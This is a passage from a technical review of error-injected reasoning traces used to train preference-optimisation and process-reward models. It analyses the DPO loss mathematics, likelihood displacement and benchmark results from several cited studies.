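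Only the calculation error produces a false equation. The other five rules recompute the result, so an arithmetic checker would accept equations such as 72 ÷ 2 = 36 or 72 = 72. The error is that the equation doesn't fit the problem. Preference pairs built from these five types would therefore contrast sound and unsound reasoning, not just correct and incorrect arithmetic.

The results can still look artificial. The researchers fitted a distribution for the random factor in the calculation error to the size of the model's own mistakes. The size may be realistic, but one printed example has 6 × 2 = 10.41722 students. A model could learn to reject that solution just because the number of students isn't whole. Hallucinated operands also give it an easy cue when they turn a small purchase into one costing 30,024 dollars.

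Replacing values by searching the text can add an extra, unlabelled error to the trace. Suppose a template drew 2 boxes of 6 pens at 12 dollars each. If the injector changed 2 × 6 = 12 pens to 2 + 6 = 8 and then replaced every later 12, it would also change the price to 8 dollars. A template program that keeps its formulas can avoid this, because the formulas show which 12 is the number of pens.

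### The effect of imitating corrupted traces

Misra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the model imitate the corrupted solutions, rather than using them as rejected traces, so their study shows what could happen if a flawed trace ended up as the chosen trace in a preference pair. They prepared 361 versions of the training data, varying the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Their main measure was how often at least one of two attempts gave the correct final answer.

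Training on clean solutions gave 43.61% accuracy. When every solution was corrupted, average accuracy across versions fell to 13.80%, and the worst version dropped 43.57 points to almost zero. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. Accuracy fell as the share of any of the six error types grew, but more slowly for hallucinated operands.

Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and wrong steps followed by the correct answer did the least, probably because the test graded only the final answer. The result is weak evidence about which kind of corruption does more harm to the reasoning itself.

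The researchers then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several solutions to each problem and favours those with better rewards than the rest of the group. The reward depended on the final answer. GRPO reached 60.71% when it started from clean fine-tuning. When it started from corrupted fine-tuning, the averages came within half a point of that figure at every level of corruption, and the worst individual version was only 1.83 points below it.

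Some fine-tuning still helped, because GRPO alone reached just 35.00%. But the content of the examples hardly seemed to matter. Fine-tuning on eight three-line additions with random, incorrect sums, followed by GRPO, gave 69.30%, while eight correct additions gave 60.93%. The gap between these scores suggests that individual runs can vary by several points. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, while reinforcement learning taught it to solve the problems.

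That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but "restores reasoning" in the paper's title is a stronger claim than the test supports, because the evaluation did not grade the steps. The repaired models could have reached more correct answers while keeping some bad habits. The experiments also cover only one small model and one dataset. They show that imitating propagated errors can be very harmful and that later training on problems with checkable answers can reverse the loss in accuracy, but they do not show whether DPO on mislabelled preference pairs would do comparable damage.

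### Injecting errors into proofs

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use logic problems, which allow a complete derivability check. Their facts are statements that are either true or false, and their rules connect facts with "and", "or", "if" and "exactly one of". The pipeline has five stages:

1. It starts from a target conclusion and works backwards through a pool of rule templates. A symbolic prover checks each step, producing a correct chain from the starting facts to the target.
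2. It chooses a step and an error type that fits the rule used there.
3. It checks that the corrupted conclusion cannot be derived from the original facts and earlier steps. If the conclusion is still derivable, the pipeline discards the example.
4. It treats the corrupted conclusion as a known fact and recomputes the later steps.
5. A language model translates both chains into English, with the same character, background story and sentence for each fact.

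In one printed example, exactly one of two statements about a character called London must be true. The chain has established that the first is false, so the second, that London learned to navigate by sound, must be true. The corrupted step treats "exactly one" as "both or neither" and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound. This conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps, so the error passes the derivability check.

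The training set has 20,000 examples and 11 types of error. Three of the types, which confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of", account for 54% of the examples. Another 21% are structural errors: using a rule in the wrong direction, repeating a step, reasoning in a circle or skipping a prerequisite. Because the conclusion of a structural error may be true, the program replaces the derivability check with a test of whether the step violates the direction of the rule or the required order, or creates a circle.

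A second printed example shows why this separate test is necessary. The correct chain establishes that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to conclude that he enjoys baking. The corrupted chain omits the step about pastries and states directly that he enjoys baking. The remaining steps are the same, including the correct final conclusion, so an answer check would accept both chains. The corrupted chain is also one step shorter, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn to use length as a cue.

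The two printed examples show the error checks better than they show propagation. The error in the London example is in the last step, and the wrong step in the Monkey Buns example reaches a true conclusion, so neither example shows a false conclusion changing later steps.

The English translation may also contain cues to the label. To avoid this, Chi and Wang tell the translating model not to use words such as "error", "invalid" or "unsupported" in the text given to the PRM. But they also tell it in the prompt whether each step is correct, and ask it to explain why a correct conclusion fits. Correct and incorrect steps could therefore differ in style even without the forbidden words.

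### Results for process reward models

Chi and Wang used the traces to train PRMs, not to run DPO. Like Uesato and colleagues, they labelled every step from the first error onwards as wrong. The propagated step "25% of 74 is 18.50" in the pen example would therefore count as wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct.

In the test of the PRMs, a base model wrote eight solutions to each logic problem. The PRM scored every step, gave each solution the score of its weakest step and picked the solution with the highest score. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 0.528 with the untrained model scoring to 0.591 with the trained PRM. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The model writing the solutions had not changed, so the gains came from picking better ones.

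The comparison with other methods is less clear. For Qwen, a publicly released mathematical variant scored 0.610, almost as much as the new PRM, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 0.540. For Llama, Chi and Wang report 0.574 for the same majority vote, but their seven printed scores for it average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the PRM. On one benchmark, the printed majority score is also above the supposed upper limit for choosing among the eight solutions. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the Llama results do not show that the PRM beats a simple vote.

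Training on logic also helped a little with mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The highest of these scores is less than half the lowest score among the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematical solutions, although they used a different base model. The steady increase suggests that some of what the PRM learned from logic carries over to natural mistakes in mathematics.

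Chi and Wang also tested general-purpose models on 100 of their own traces, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 did best, classifying 94.1% of steps correctly but finding the first error in only 82.5% of traces. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5% on the same measures. Chi and Wang take the gap as evidence that finding the first error requires more than classifying steps.

Part of the gap arises because a judge has to get five decisions in a row right to find an error in the fifth step. With 94.1% accuracy and independent mistakes, it would do so about 74% of the time, so Gemini's 82.5% is no worse than we would expect from its step accuracy. Still, the test shows that a model with a high step score can misplace many first errors, which matters to anyone using a model to check where an injector has put its mistake.

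### Errors written by language models

Rules take little compute and are repeatable, but they can only make the errors that somebody has programmed. A language model could misread "25% off" as applying to just one of the six boxes, which swapping operators would never produce. *FormalRx* similarly argues that its taxonomy-guided model can introduce subtle errors of meaning that depend on the mathematical context. *SeaPO* (2025) has the model itself insert errors of predefined types into correct answers.

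The difficulty is getting a model to make the requested type of error. Yang and Li studied this with five classes of student error: careless slips, missing knowledge, misconceptions, wrong choice of method, and "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together. In a pilot, 18 of GPT-5's 100 solutions missed the requested class, including 10 of the 20 attempts at structural blindness.

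Their main experiment used 20 university-level questions, nine generation methods and three model set-ups. An output counted as a success if it was wrong, contained the requested class of error and committed to an answer. The success rate ranged from 50% to 71%. Averaged over the nine generation methods, slips, misconceptions and wrong choices of method succeeded 77% to 92% of the time on every set-up. Missing knowledge never got above 35%, largely because models often wrote that they were unsure, which the scoring rule counted as a refusal. That rule overturned 376 outputs that would otherwise have counted as successes.

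Yang and Li also tried several ways to raise the rate. Giving the model the correct final answer changed it by +7, −1 and +5 percentage points on the three set-ups. Adding a second model to check each draft and return its objections for another attempt raised it by a further 9, 7 and 3 points. Expanding the prompt from 8 examples to 25 lowered the rate by 5 to 9 points. There were only 20 questions, so most of these differences could be due to the choice of questions. One author assigned all the labels, knowing which class each solution was meant to represent.

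The checking model was not a very good filter. When GPT-5 judged 100 of its own drafts, of which 62 were suitable, it accepted 92. Only 65% of those were suitable, so it must have let through about 32 of the 38 bad ones. Retrying also uses many tokens. In a larger run with a limit of five attempts, a typical example took about 15,000 tokens, and the top 5% took more than 63,000. The checker still rejected every attempt in 11% of cases with feedback and 21% without it.

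These rates probably understate how well a model can inject errors, because Yang and Li never supplied a complete correct solution to edit. When GPT-4o edited correct traces for *Socratic-PRMBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 92.7% of the results to be plausible and of the right type. Song and colleagues' human volunteers approved a similar share of edited traces, and found that over 98% really differed from the originals. Editing looks more reliable than writing a wrong solution from scratch, though the questions, error types and standards differ too much for a direct comparison.

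The figures for edited traces also depend on who checks the traces. Gemini agreed with human annotators 93.3% of the time on the *Socratic-PRMBench* traces, but a judge that accepted nearly everything could reach similar agreement if most of the traces were good. For *FormalRx*, Claude Sonnet 4 both inserted the errors and reclassified them in a separate call. A manual check of 200 examples found 98% of the labels correct. This is better evidence, although each example is a single formal statement rather than a chain of steps.

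For problems built from templates, a person or a language model can write plausible wrong formulas for each step once, and someone can check them by hand. A program can then insert these formulas into thousands of problems and recompute the rest of each solution exactly. The errors are still limited to those written in advance, but the amount of checking no longer grows with the number of pairs.

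## What the training loss does with two traces that differ at one step

A correct trace and its corrupted copy are identical up to the injected error. In DPO, this shared opening cancels out of the loss, so the loss for a pair of whole traces depends only on the text from the error onwards. This includes the text after the error, which can affect the loss more than the error itself does.

### Why the shared opening cancels

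Each token has its own log-ratio between the model in training and the frozen reference:

$$a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the DPO margin as the sum of these terms over the chosen trace minus their sum over the rejected one. Suppose the traces first differ at token $m$. Every token before $m$ is the same in both traces and follows the same text, so its $a_t$ is the same too. It appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

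$$\text{margin} = \sum_{t \ge m} a_t^w - \sum_{t \ge m} a_t^l.$$

These two sums are the log-ratios of the continuations, given the question and the shared opening. Whole-trace DPO therefore has the same loss as DPO with the shared steps moved into the prompt. The losses are equal for every setting of the weights, so the gradients are equal too.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes masking the shared opening tokens out of the DPO loss. With plain DPO the mask changes nothing, because those tokens already cancel. It can matter with other losses, such as SimPO, a variant without a reference model that divides each trace's log-probability by its number of tokens. If the chosen trace has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 50, a shared token's log-probability is weighted by 1/60 in the chosen trace and 1/50 in the rejected one, so training lowers the probability of the shared, correct steps.

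Training can still change the probability of the opening steps, even though their terms cancel in the loss, because updates for the later steps change weights that all tokens depend on.

Separately sampled traces usually diverge early. One may begin "Maya buys 6 × 12 = 72 pens" and the other "There are 72 pens in 6 boxes". Both statements are correct, but DPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Even if the traces later use the same words, the preceding text differs, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. Nearly every token therefore enters the loss, and the label doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. Some of this noise should average out over many pairs, since a harmless phrase will appear in both preferred and rejected traces. Setlur and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account of step-level credit, in which DPO weights each step by its advantage,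 the change it makes to the chance of success.

### The argument that shared steps confuse DPO

Zhao, Min and colleagues argue in *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI 2026) that DPO suits mathematics poorly because sampled solutions often open with the same steps. They write that shared prefixes "can confuse the DPO loss", which they say requires a large gap in likelihood between the two responses. Prefixes that match token for token cannot do this, because their terms cancel in the loss. DPO also needs no initial gap, since the margin measures change from the reference model and starts at zero for every pair.

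In the paper's illustration, three sampled solutions to a binomial expansion problem begin "We can use", "We will first consider" and "Expand". The first two openings share only the word "We", and the third shares no words with either. All three paraphrase the same idea, but the different wordings cause trouble because DPO will reward one wording of a sound step and penalise another.

The experiments cannot show whether shared openings do harm. Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 hard problems with reference solutions. For whole-solution DPO, the chosen trace was the reference solution and the rejected trace was a wrong solution sampled from the reference model. Because the two come from different sources, they will rarely share an opening. For step-level DPO, they gave the model the first few reference steps, asked for the next one, and used its attempt as the rejected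 step. Their full method, ISLA, keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. A pair's score is how much the reference step improves the model's accuracy, multiplied by how unlikely the model found that step.

| Training data | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| Whole solutions | 33.0 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| All step pairs | 38.4 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| Step pairs selected at random | 37.7 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
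| Step pairs selected by ISLA | 39.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 |

The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks. The selected sets contain 20% of the chosen tokens for the smallest model and 12% for the others. Step pairs beat whole solutions by 1.0 to 5.4 points, but the two conditions differ in both rejected text and unit, so the gain could come from either. At the smaller data size, the advantage also depends on careful selection, because random step pairs did worse than whole solutions on the two larger models.

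The step pairs are also weak because the method treats the model's attempt as wrong without checking it. A model that fails a hard problem may still get its early steps right, and a correct step worded differently from the preferred one would then become the rejected step. Error injection avoids this problem if the injector has confirmed that the step is wrong.

### What happens after the error

In the pen problem, the correct trace multiplies 72 pens by 2 dollars, and the corrupted trace adds the two numbers instead. The rejected trace can end at several points, and the model learns something different from each.

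| Rejected text after 6 × 12 = 72 | What training makes less likely |
|---|---|
| 72 + 2 = 74; 25% of 74 = 18.50; 74 − 18.50 = 55.50 | The wrong operator, and valid steps from the wrong price |
| 72 + 2 = 74; 25% of 144 = 36; 144 − 36 = 108 | The wrong operator, and a return to the right price |
| 72 + 2 = 74 | The wrong operator, and a correct sum |
| 72 + | The wrong operator alone |

When the error propagates to later steps, DPO lowers the probability of the discount and the final price, even though they follow validly from 74, because the loss applies one label to everything after the split. At the discount step, this roughly trains the model not to write "25% of it is 18.50" after a full price of 74. The probability has to shift to other continuations, but the pair contains no example of what to write instead. It could shift to an explicit correction, which would be useful, to a return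 to 144 without acknowledging the error, or to bad arithmetic.

Pairs from the same template can also conflict. In another problem the full price may really be 74 dollars, so the chosen trace will contain the step that this pair penalises. The model can reconcile the two pairs by attending to how each trace arrived at 74, but this is harder to learn than choosing the right operator.

The later steps also weaken the correction of the wrong operator. When the model solves the problem itself, its chance of making this mistake depends on the probability of "+" after "72". Lowering the probability of later steps in a corrupted trace need not change that chance, but it does widen the margin, which reduces the weight of the update on every token. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 from the operator alone would give a logistic factor of 0.475. If the later steps add another 9, the factor falls to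 0.27, and the update that corrects the operator shrinks with it.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in extracting facts from text as structured records, where the chosen and rejected records differ in only a few tokens, such as the label of one entity. The paper uses the term "gradient dilution" for the spread of training effort over tokens that do not decide whether a record is correct.

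Truncating both traces after the wrong step removes the later text from the loss, but the loss still penalises "74" after "72 + 2 =", which is correct arithmetic. Ending the traces at the operator avoids this too, though only when the first differing token is itself the mistake. In a calculation error such as 72 × 2 = 151.2, the wrong token comes at the end. A truncated trace should also have no end-of-text marker, or training may teach the model to stop halfway through a solution.

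With truncation, the correct later steps receive no training, and the model never trains on a complete wrong solution with its wrong answer. These omissions matter little if the model already handles the later steps well. Truncating only the rejected trace would keep the full chosen one, but training could then lower the loss considerably through easy later steps in the chosen trace. Truncating both seems the better default for teaching a model to avoid one known error. Teaching it to recover from an error would require a different pair, with a shared opening that contains the mistake and a chosen continuation that corrects it.

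### How the chosen trace can lose probability

Truncating the traces does not prevent likelihood displacement, because the DPO loss still depends only on the difference between the two traces' changes in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.313 if the chosen trace falls by 2 nats (units of natural log-probability) and the rejected trace falls by 12. The loss is the same if the chosen trace rises by 10 nats and the rejected trace does not change. In the first case, the chosen trace keeps about 14% of its former probability.

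The chosen trace's log-probability may not be able to rise by 10 nats, because it cannot exceed zero. If it starts at −3, it can gain at most 3 nats, so the rejected trace's log-probability, which has no lower bound, must fall by at least 7 to produce a margin of 10. Fine-tuning on uniform template text can easily bring the log-probabilities of correct traces this close to zero.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show how a single update can lower both traces. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the directions in weight space that raise each one fastest. DPO moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small update, the changes are approximately

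$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right),$$

where $C$ is positive and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the gradients point the same way. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 5. The chosen trace then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The margin has grown by $3C$, so the loss improves, but the good trace has become less likely. If the inner product were below 4, the chosen trace would rise.

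Nearly identical traces tend to have similar gradients. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) observed in *Smaug* that chosen traces lost probability when they differed from the rejected traces by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues adopt the same assumptions and work out the change in probability token by token for two responses that differ at only one position. The probabilities of the tokens before that position do not change, the probability of the chosen token at that position rises, and the probability of every later token in the chosen response falls or stays level.

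The fall depends on the model being more confident about the next correct token after the correct step than after the wrong one, as it usually is. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen trace and 0.6 in the rejected one. The chosen trace pushes the token up in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, 0.1, while the rejected trace pushes it down in proportion to 0.4. If the two contexts are similar enough for the updates to carry over, together they lower the token's probability.

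Their simplified model makes it possible to compare sizes. If the model divides its probability between two tokens, the numbers above lower the chosen token's log-probability by 0.06 units. An operator with a probability of 0.8, set against a wrong one with 0.1, gains 0.3 units, so about five such later tokens would cancel the gain. (The printed theorem gives this gain as 1 plus the difference between the two probabilities, but differentiating the softmax function gives 1 minus it. The direction is the same.)

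A small experiment with GPT-2 agreed with the theory. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to prefer the correct sentiment label for a tweet over the opposite one. When the response was only "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. It fell when both responses continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with a longer shared phrase. This is the most direct evidence here for truncation, though a sentiment label is very different from a mathematical step. In the pen problem, the trace without propagation is the closest match, because its later steps repeat the correct ones word for word. Propagated steps keep most of the correct steps' wording but differ in their numbers.

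Ending both traces at the step where they differ does not fully prevent likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found it even when each response was a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of "yes".

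Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In their explanation, each token has a vector, and DPO moves the model's internal state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may suit some third token better than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues had proved that single-token pairs behave well, but they assumed that the internal states stay fixed and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. If arithmetic operators have similar vectors, as is plausible, training a model to prefer "×" to "+" might make "÷" more likely, but Razin and colleagues did not test this.

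For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score is zero for identical responses and negative for different ones, unless the rejected sum is the larger vector, which is common when the rejected response is longer. If an injected error leaves most of the trace unchanged, the pair should therefore score close to zero, higher than a pair of clearly different responses of similar length.

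Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on chat data by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. Ranking the groups by CHES perfectly matched their order by severity of displacement, while edit distance, which the *Smaug* work suggested as a measure, did not predict severity. Injected errors could still cause displacement, because even the most similar pairs in a chat dataset may differ far more than a trace and its corrupted copy.

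The harm depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In mathematics, the probability that a correct trace loses might go to a correct paraphrase or to a wrong solution. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement does more harm there because few responses are correct. Many other DPO runs have improved benchmark scores, so a falling chosen log-probability is a warning sign but does not prove that training has damaged the model.

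### Remedies for displacement

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen trace becomes less likely than it was under the reference. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) writes the penalty as

$$\alpha \cdot \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

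and reports that Pal and colleagues used weights $\alpha$ from 5 to 500. With a weight of 5, the chosen trace that fell by 2 nats incurs a penalty of 10, which wipes out its margin of 10 and returns the loss to 0.693. The trace that rose by 10 nats incurs no penalty and keeps its loss of 0.313, so the two outcomes are no longer equivalent.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability approaches zero, and that rejected responses still dominate training. The first objection seems weak for long traces, whose probability is tiny from the start. The penalty depends on how far that probability falls relative to the reference, so at these weights even a fall of 1 nat in log-probability matters. The second objection is more serious, because protecting the chosen trace does not control which other traces gain probability when the rejected one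 loses it.

A simpler remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen trace to the DPO loss. Yuan and colleagues compared a range of methods on a summarisation dataset. Both log-probabilities tended to fall under plain DPO, while the chosen one consistently rose under the four methods that explicitly reward or protect it, including DPOP. With injected-error pairs, the shared opening does not cancel out of the added term, so training again raises the probability of the opening steps. This is harmless if those steps are correct, but whole-trace and continuation pairs are no longer equivalent. RISE, a method that trains on injected errors, applies a likelihood term only when the chosen trace's probability drops below its value under the reference model. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute about 0.3 points of accuracy to this term in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*.

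Filtering removes the pairs that cause the most displacement. In the refusal experiment, keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did. Filtering is an awkward remedy for error injection, which is meant to make pairs that differ in one small respect. A filter that strict would discard 95% of the pairs and probably keep those in which the error changed the most text, so it might keep longer propagated errors and remove the cleanest edits.

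Fodeh and colleagues instead protect individual tokens by adding a likelihood term for the decisive tokens in the chosen record when the model gives them too little probability. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, this improved the measures that depend on labels and relations by 11.59% relative to supervised fine-tuning, and it beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. With error injection, the changed token is known, so a similar scheme would be easy to apply to corrupted traces. But the task they tested was extraction, which has fixed labels and a fixed format, so the same gain may not appear in free-form solutions.

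*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss as a whole by replacing DPO's measure of drift from the reference model. It proves that a certain condition is necessary for the new measure to resist displacement, but does not prove that the condition is sufficient. The resulting loss reduced displacement in experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

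*ACPO* (2026) treats chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically in models that handle images and text. Under standard DPO, the chosen response's implicit reward ($\beta$ times its log-ratio) rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to about −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but a reward of +2 means the chosen response is still more likely than under the reference. If training started from that reference, the response had lost part of an earlier gain, which is not displacement under the definition of Razin and colleagues. A training log should therefore show the chosen log-probability relative to its starting value as well as its recent trend.

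It is unclear how much any of these changes improves the final model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a fine-tuning term largely suppressed the decline in the likelihood of chosen responses, though the study did not test whether it would have declined without the term. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original DPO after a correction for multiple tests. For error-injected pairs, tracking both log-probabilities and adding a modest likelihood term are precautions that take little extra work, but a more elaborate loss needs evidence that it helps on the specific task.

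### What final answers can reveal about a step

The location of the error in an injected pair is known, and the cancellation makes the loss use it. With only final answers as labels, a learner has to infer which steps were good. Emadi's *The Critical Horizon* gives a lower bound on how many answers this inference requires as the chain grows longer.

The bound compares two hypotheses about step $t$ in a chain of $H$ steps, for example that the step is valid or that it contains an error. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states of the solution are immediately after that step under the two hypotheses. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference. To tell the hypotheses apart with a total error of at most $\epsilon$, counting false alarms and misses together, a test needs at least

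$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

independent final outcomes, provided that $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is no greater than 1.

For example, in a chain with two states, on course and off course, where each step has a 10% chance of switching the state in either direction, $\eta$ is $(1 - 2 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.64$. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, judging a step two steps from the end takes at least 20 outcomes. The minimum rises to about 700 at a distance of 10 steps and about 61,000 at 20 steps. A check halfway through the 20 steps would reduce the 20-step minimum to about 700. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best for the worst-placed step when every step loses information at the same rate.

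Solving the formula for the distance gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of outcomes can suffice. In Emadi's example, with a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the critical horizon is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps even when $\eta$ is 0.9.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Later steps must depend only on the current abstract state, such as the values and claims established so far, and not on the wording or route used to reach it. The two hypotheses may differ only at step $t$, with later steps working the same way under both. The final state alone must determine success. Every step must lose some information, so that $\eta < 1$.

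The last assumption fails when an error propagates through a template program. Once the full price is 74, each later result follows from it with certainty, and the answer is wrong however long the chain is, unless a later calculation cancels the error. Information is lost when a model sometimes repairs its mistakes or makes new ones after a correct step. The exponential growth therefore describes models' noisy solutions better than it describes exact arithmetic.

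The test in the theorem also uses less information than a learner would have. It counts final outcomes and ignores the text of the later steps, although Emadi's definition of outcome supervision lets the learner read the whole trace. In a chain with few states, a learner could work backwards from the late states that lead to success to the earlier states that lead to those, using far fewer samples. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues (2025) proved outcome and process supervision equivalent, up to a polynomial factor, when the training data cover the relevant states well enough. *The Critical Horizon* deals with cases where that coverage worsens exponentially with length. Long free-form solutions may be such cases, but the short problems in most template datasets probably are not.

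In Emadi's analysis, sampling several continuations from the same step helps only to a limited extent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations give no more information than about five independent ones. This limit does not necessarily apply to step labels made by sampling, because continuations that a model draws independently from one fixed text are uncorrelated given that text, as Emadi's independence condition allows. Drawing more of them then steadily improves the estimate of how often that step leads to success.

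## Benchmark experiments that train on injected errors

Most tests of preference training on injected errors measure how much an existing model's benchmark accuracy changes after training on pairs of correct and error-injected traces. Training on the correct traces can raise accuracy by itself, so this comparison can overstate the effect of the injected errors. A better baseline is a model trained only on the same correct traces.

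### Random digits in GSM8K solutions

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used a very simple injector that replaces every digit in a step of a GSM8K solution with a random one and leaves the words and symbols unchanged. For example, "48/2 = 24 clips" becomes "32/4 = 19 clips". The injector draws again if the new step matches the original, and it skips steps without digits. The new numbers are usually unrelated to the question and the equation is usually false, so a model could tell the two steps apart without following the problem.

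Each prompt contains the question and the correct steps so far, and the chosen and rejected responses are single steps. Lahlou and colleagues first fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the 34,197 steps in the GSM8K training solutions, then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO. To see whether the gains transfer, they also tested the models on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

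| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Fine-tuning on correct steps | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| DPO, random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| DPO, three random-digit versions of each step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| DPO, steps by Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| DPO, steps by Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| DPO, steps by the Falcon model already trained on random digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |

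Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K by less than a point, and DPO with random digits as the injected errors added another 3.5 points. Using three rejected versions of each step produced only five more correct answers out of 1,319 questions.

Training on steps written by other models gave worse results, but these steps are not a fair sample of natural errors. A weak model asked for the next step sometimes writes a correct one, as in one of the printed "rejected" steps, which correctly works out that Natalia sold 24 clips in May. To ensure the steps were wrong, the researchers replaced their digits with random ones too, which they found essential for good results. The rejected steps in the last three rows therefore also contain random digits, but their wording differs from that of the chosen step. DPO then penalises harmless wording along with the wrong numbers, which may explain the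 lower scores. Tripling the number of these steps lowered GSM8K accuracy to 51.40 for Gemma and 54.51 for Llama.

### How much of the gain could be chance

A test set is only a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, so its scores fluctuate. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this fluctuation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

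The standard error of a single model's score is about 1.4 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and 3 points on AQuA, which has 254. If two models made their mistakes independently, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.9 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on AQuA. Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the standard error of the difference smaller. For example, if exactly one of the two models were right on a fifth of the questions, it would be 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on AQuA.

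On GSM8K, the gain of 3.5 points over fine-tuning is between 1.8 and 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gain of 4.3 points on AQuA amounts to 11 questions, or 1.0 to 1.6 standard errors, and could easily be chance. On ARC-Challenge, random digits gave no gain over the original model.

The researchers also tried a task of joining the last letters of several words. The original model scored 16.67%, which rose to 18.67% after DPO. They describe a test of 500 questions, but neither percentage is possible in a single run of 500. Both would fit 150 questions, in which case the model solved three more after DPO.

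Results with other data are somewhat reassuring. When Lahlou and colleagues took correct steps from AQuA's training set, random digits raised accuracy to 37.40 on AQuA and 57.70 on GSM8K, compared with 31.50 and 54.89 after fine-tuning. When they started from Mistral-7B, every scheme they tried beat the original GSM8K score of 38.51.

However, they chose the DPO settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which inflates the reported scores. The scores also vary somewhat between runs. An appendix gives 58.30 instead of 58.91 for what appears to be the same random-digit set-up.

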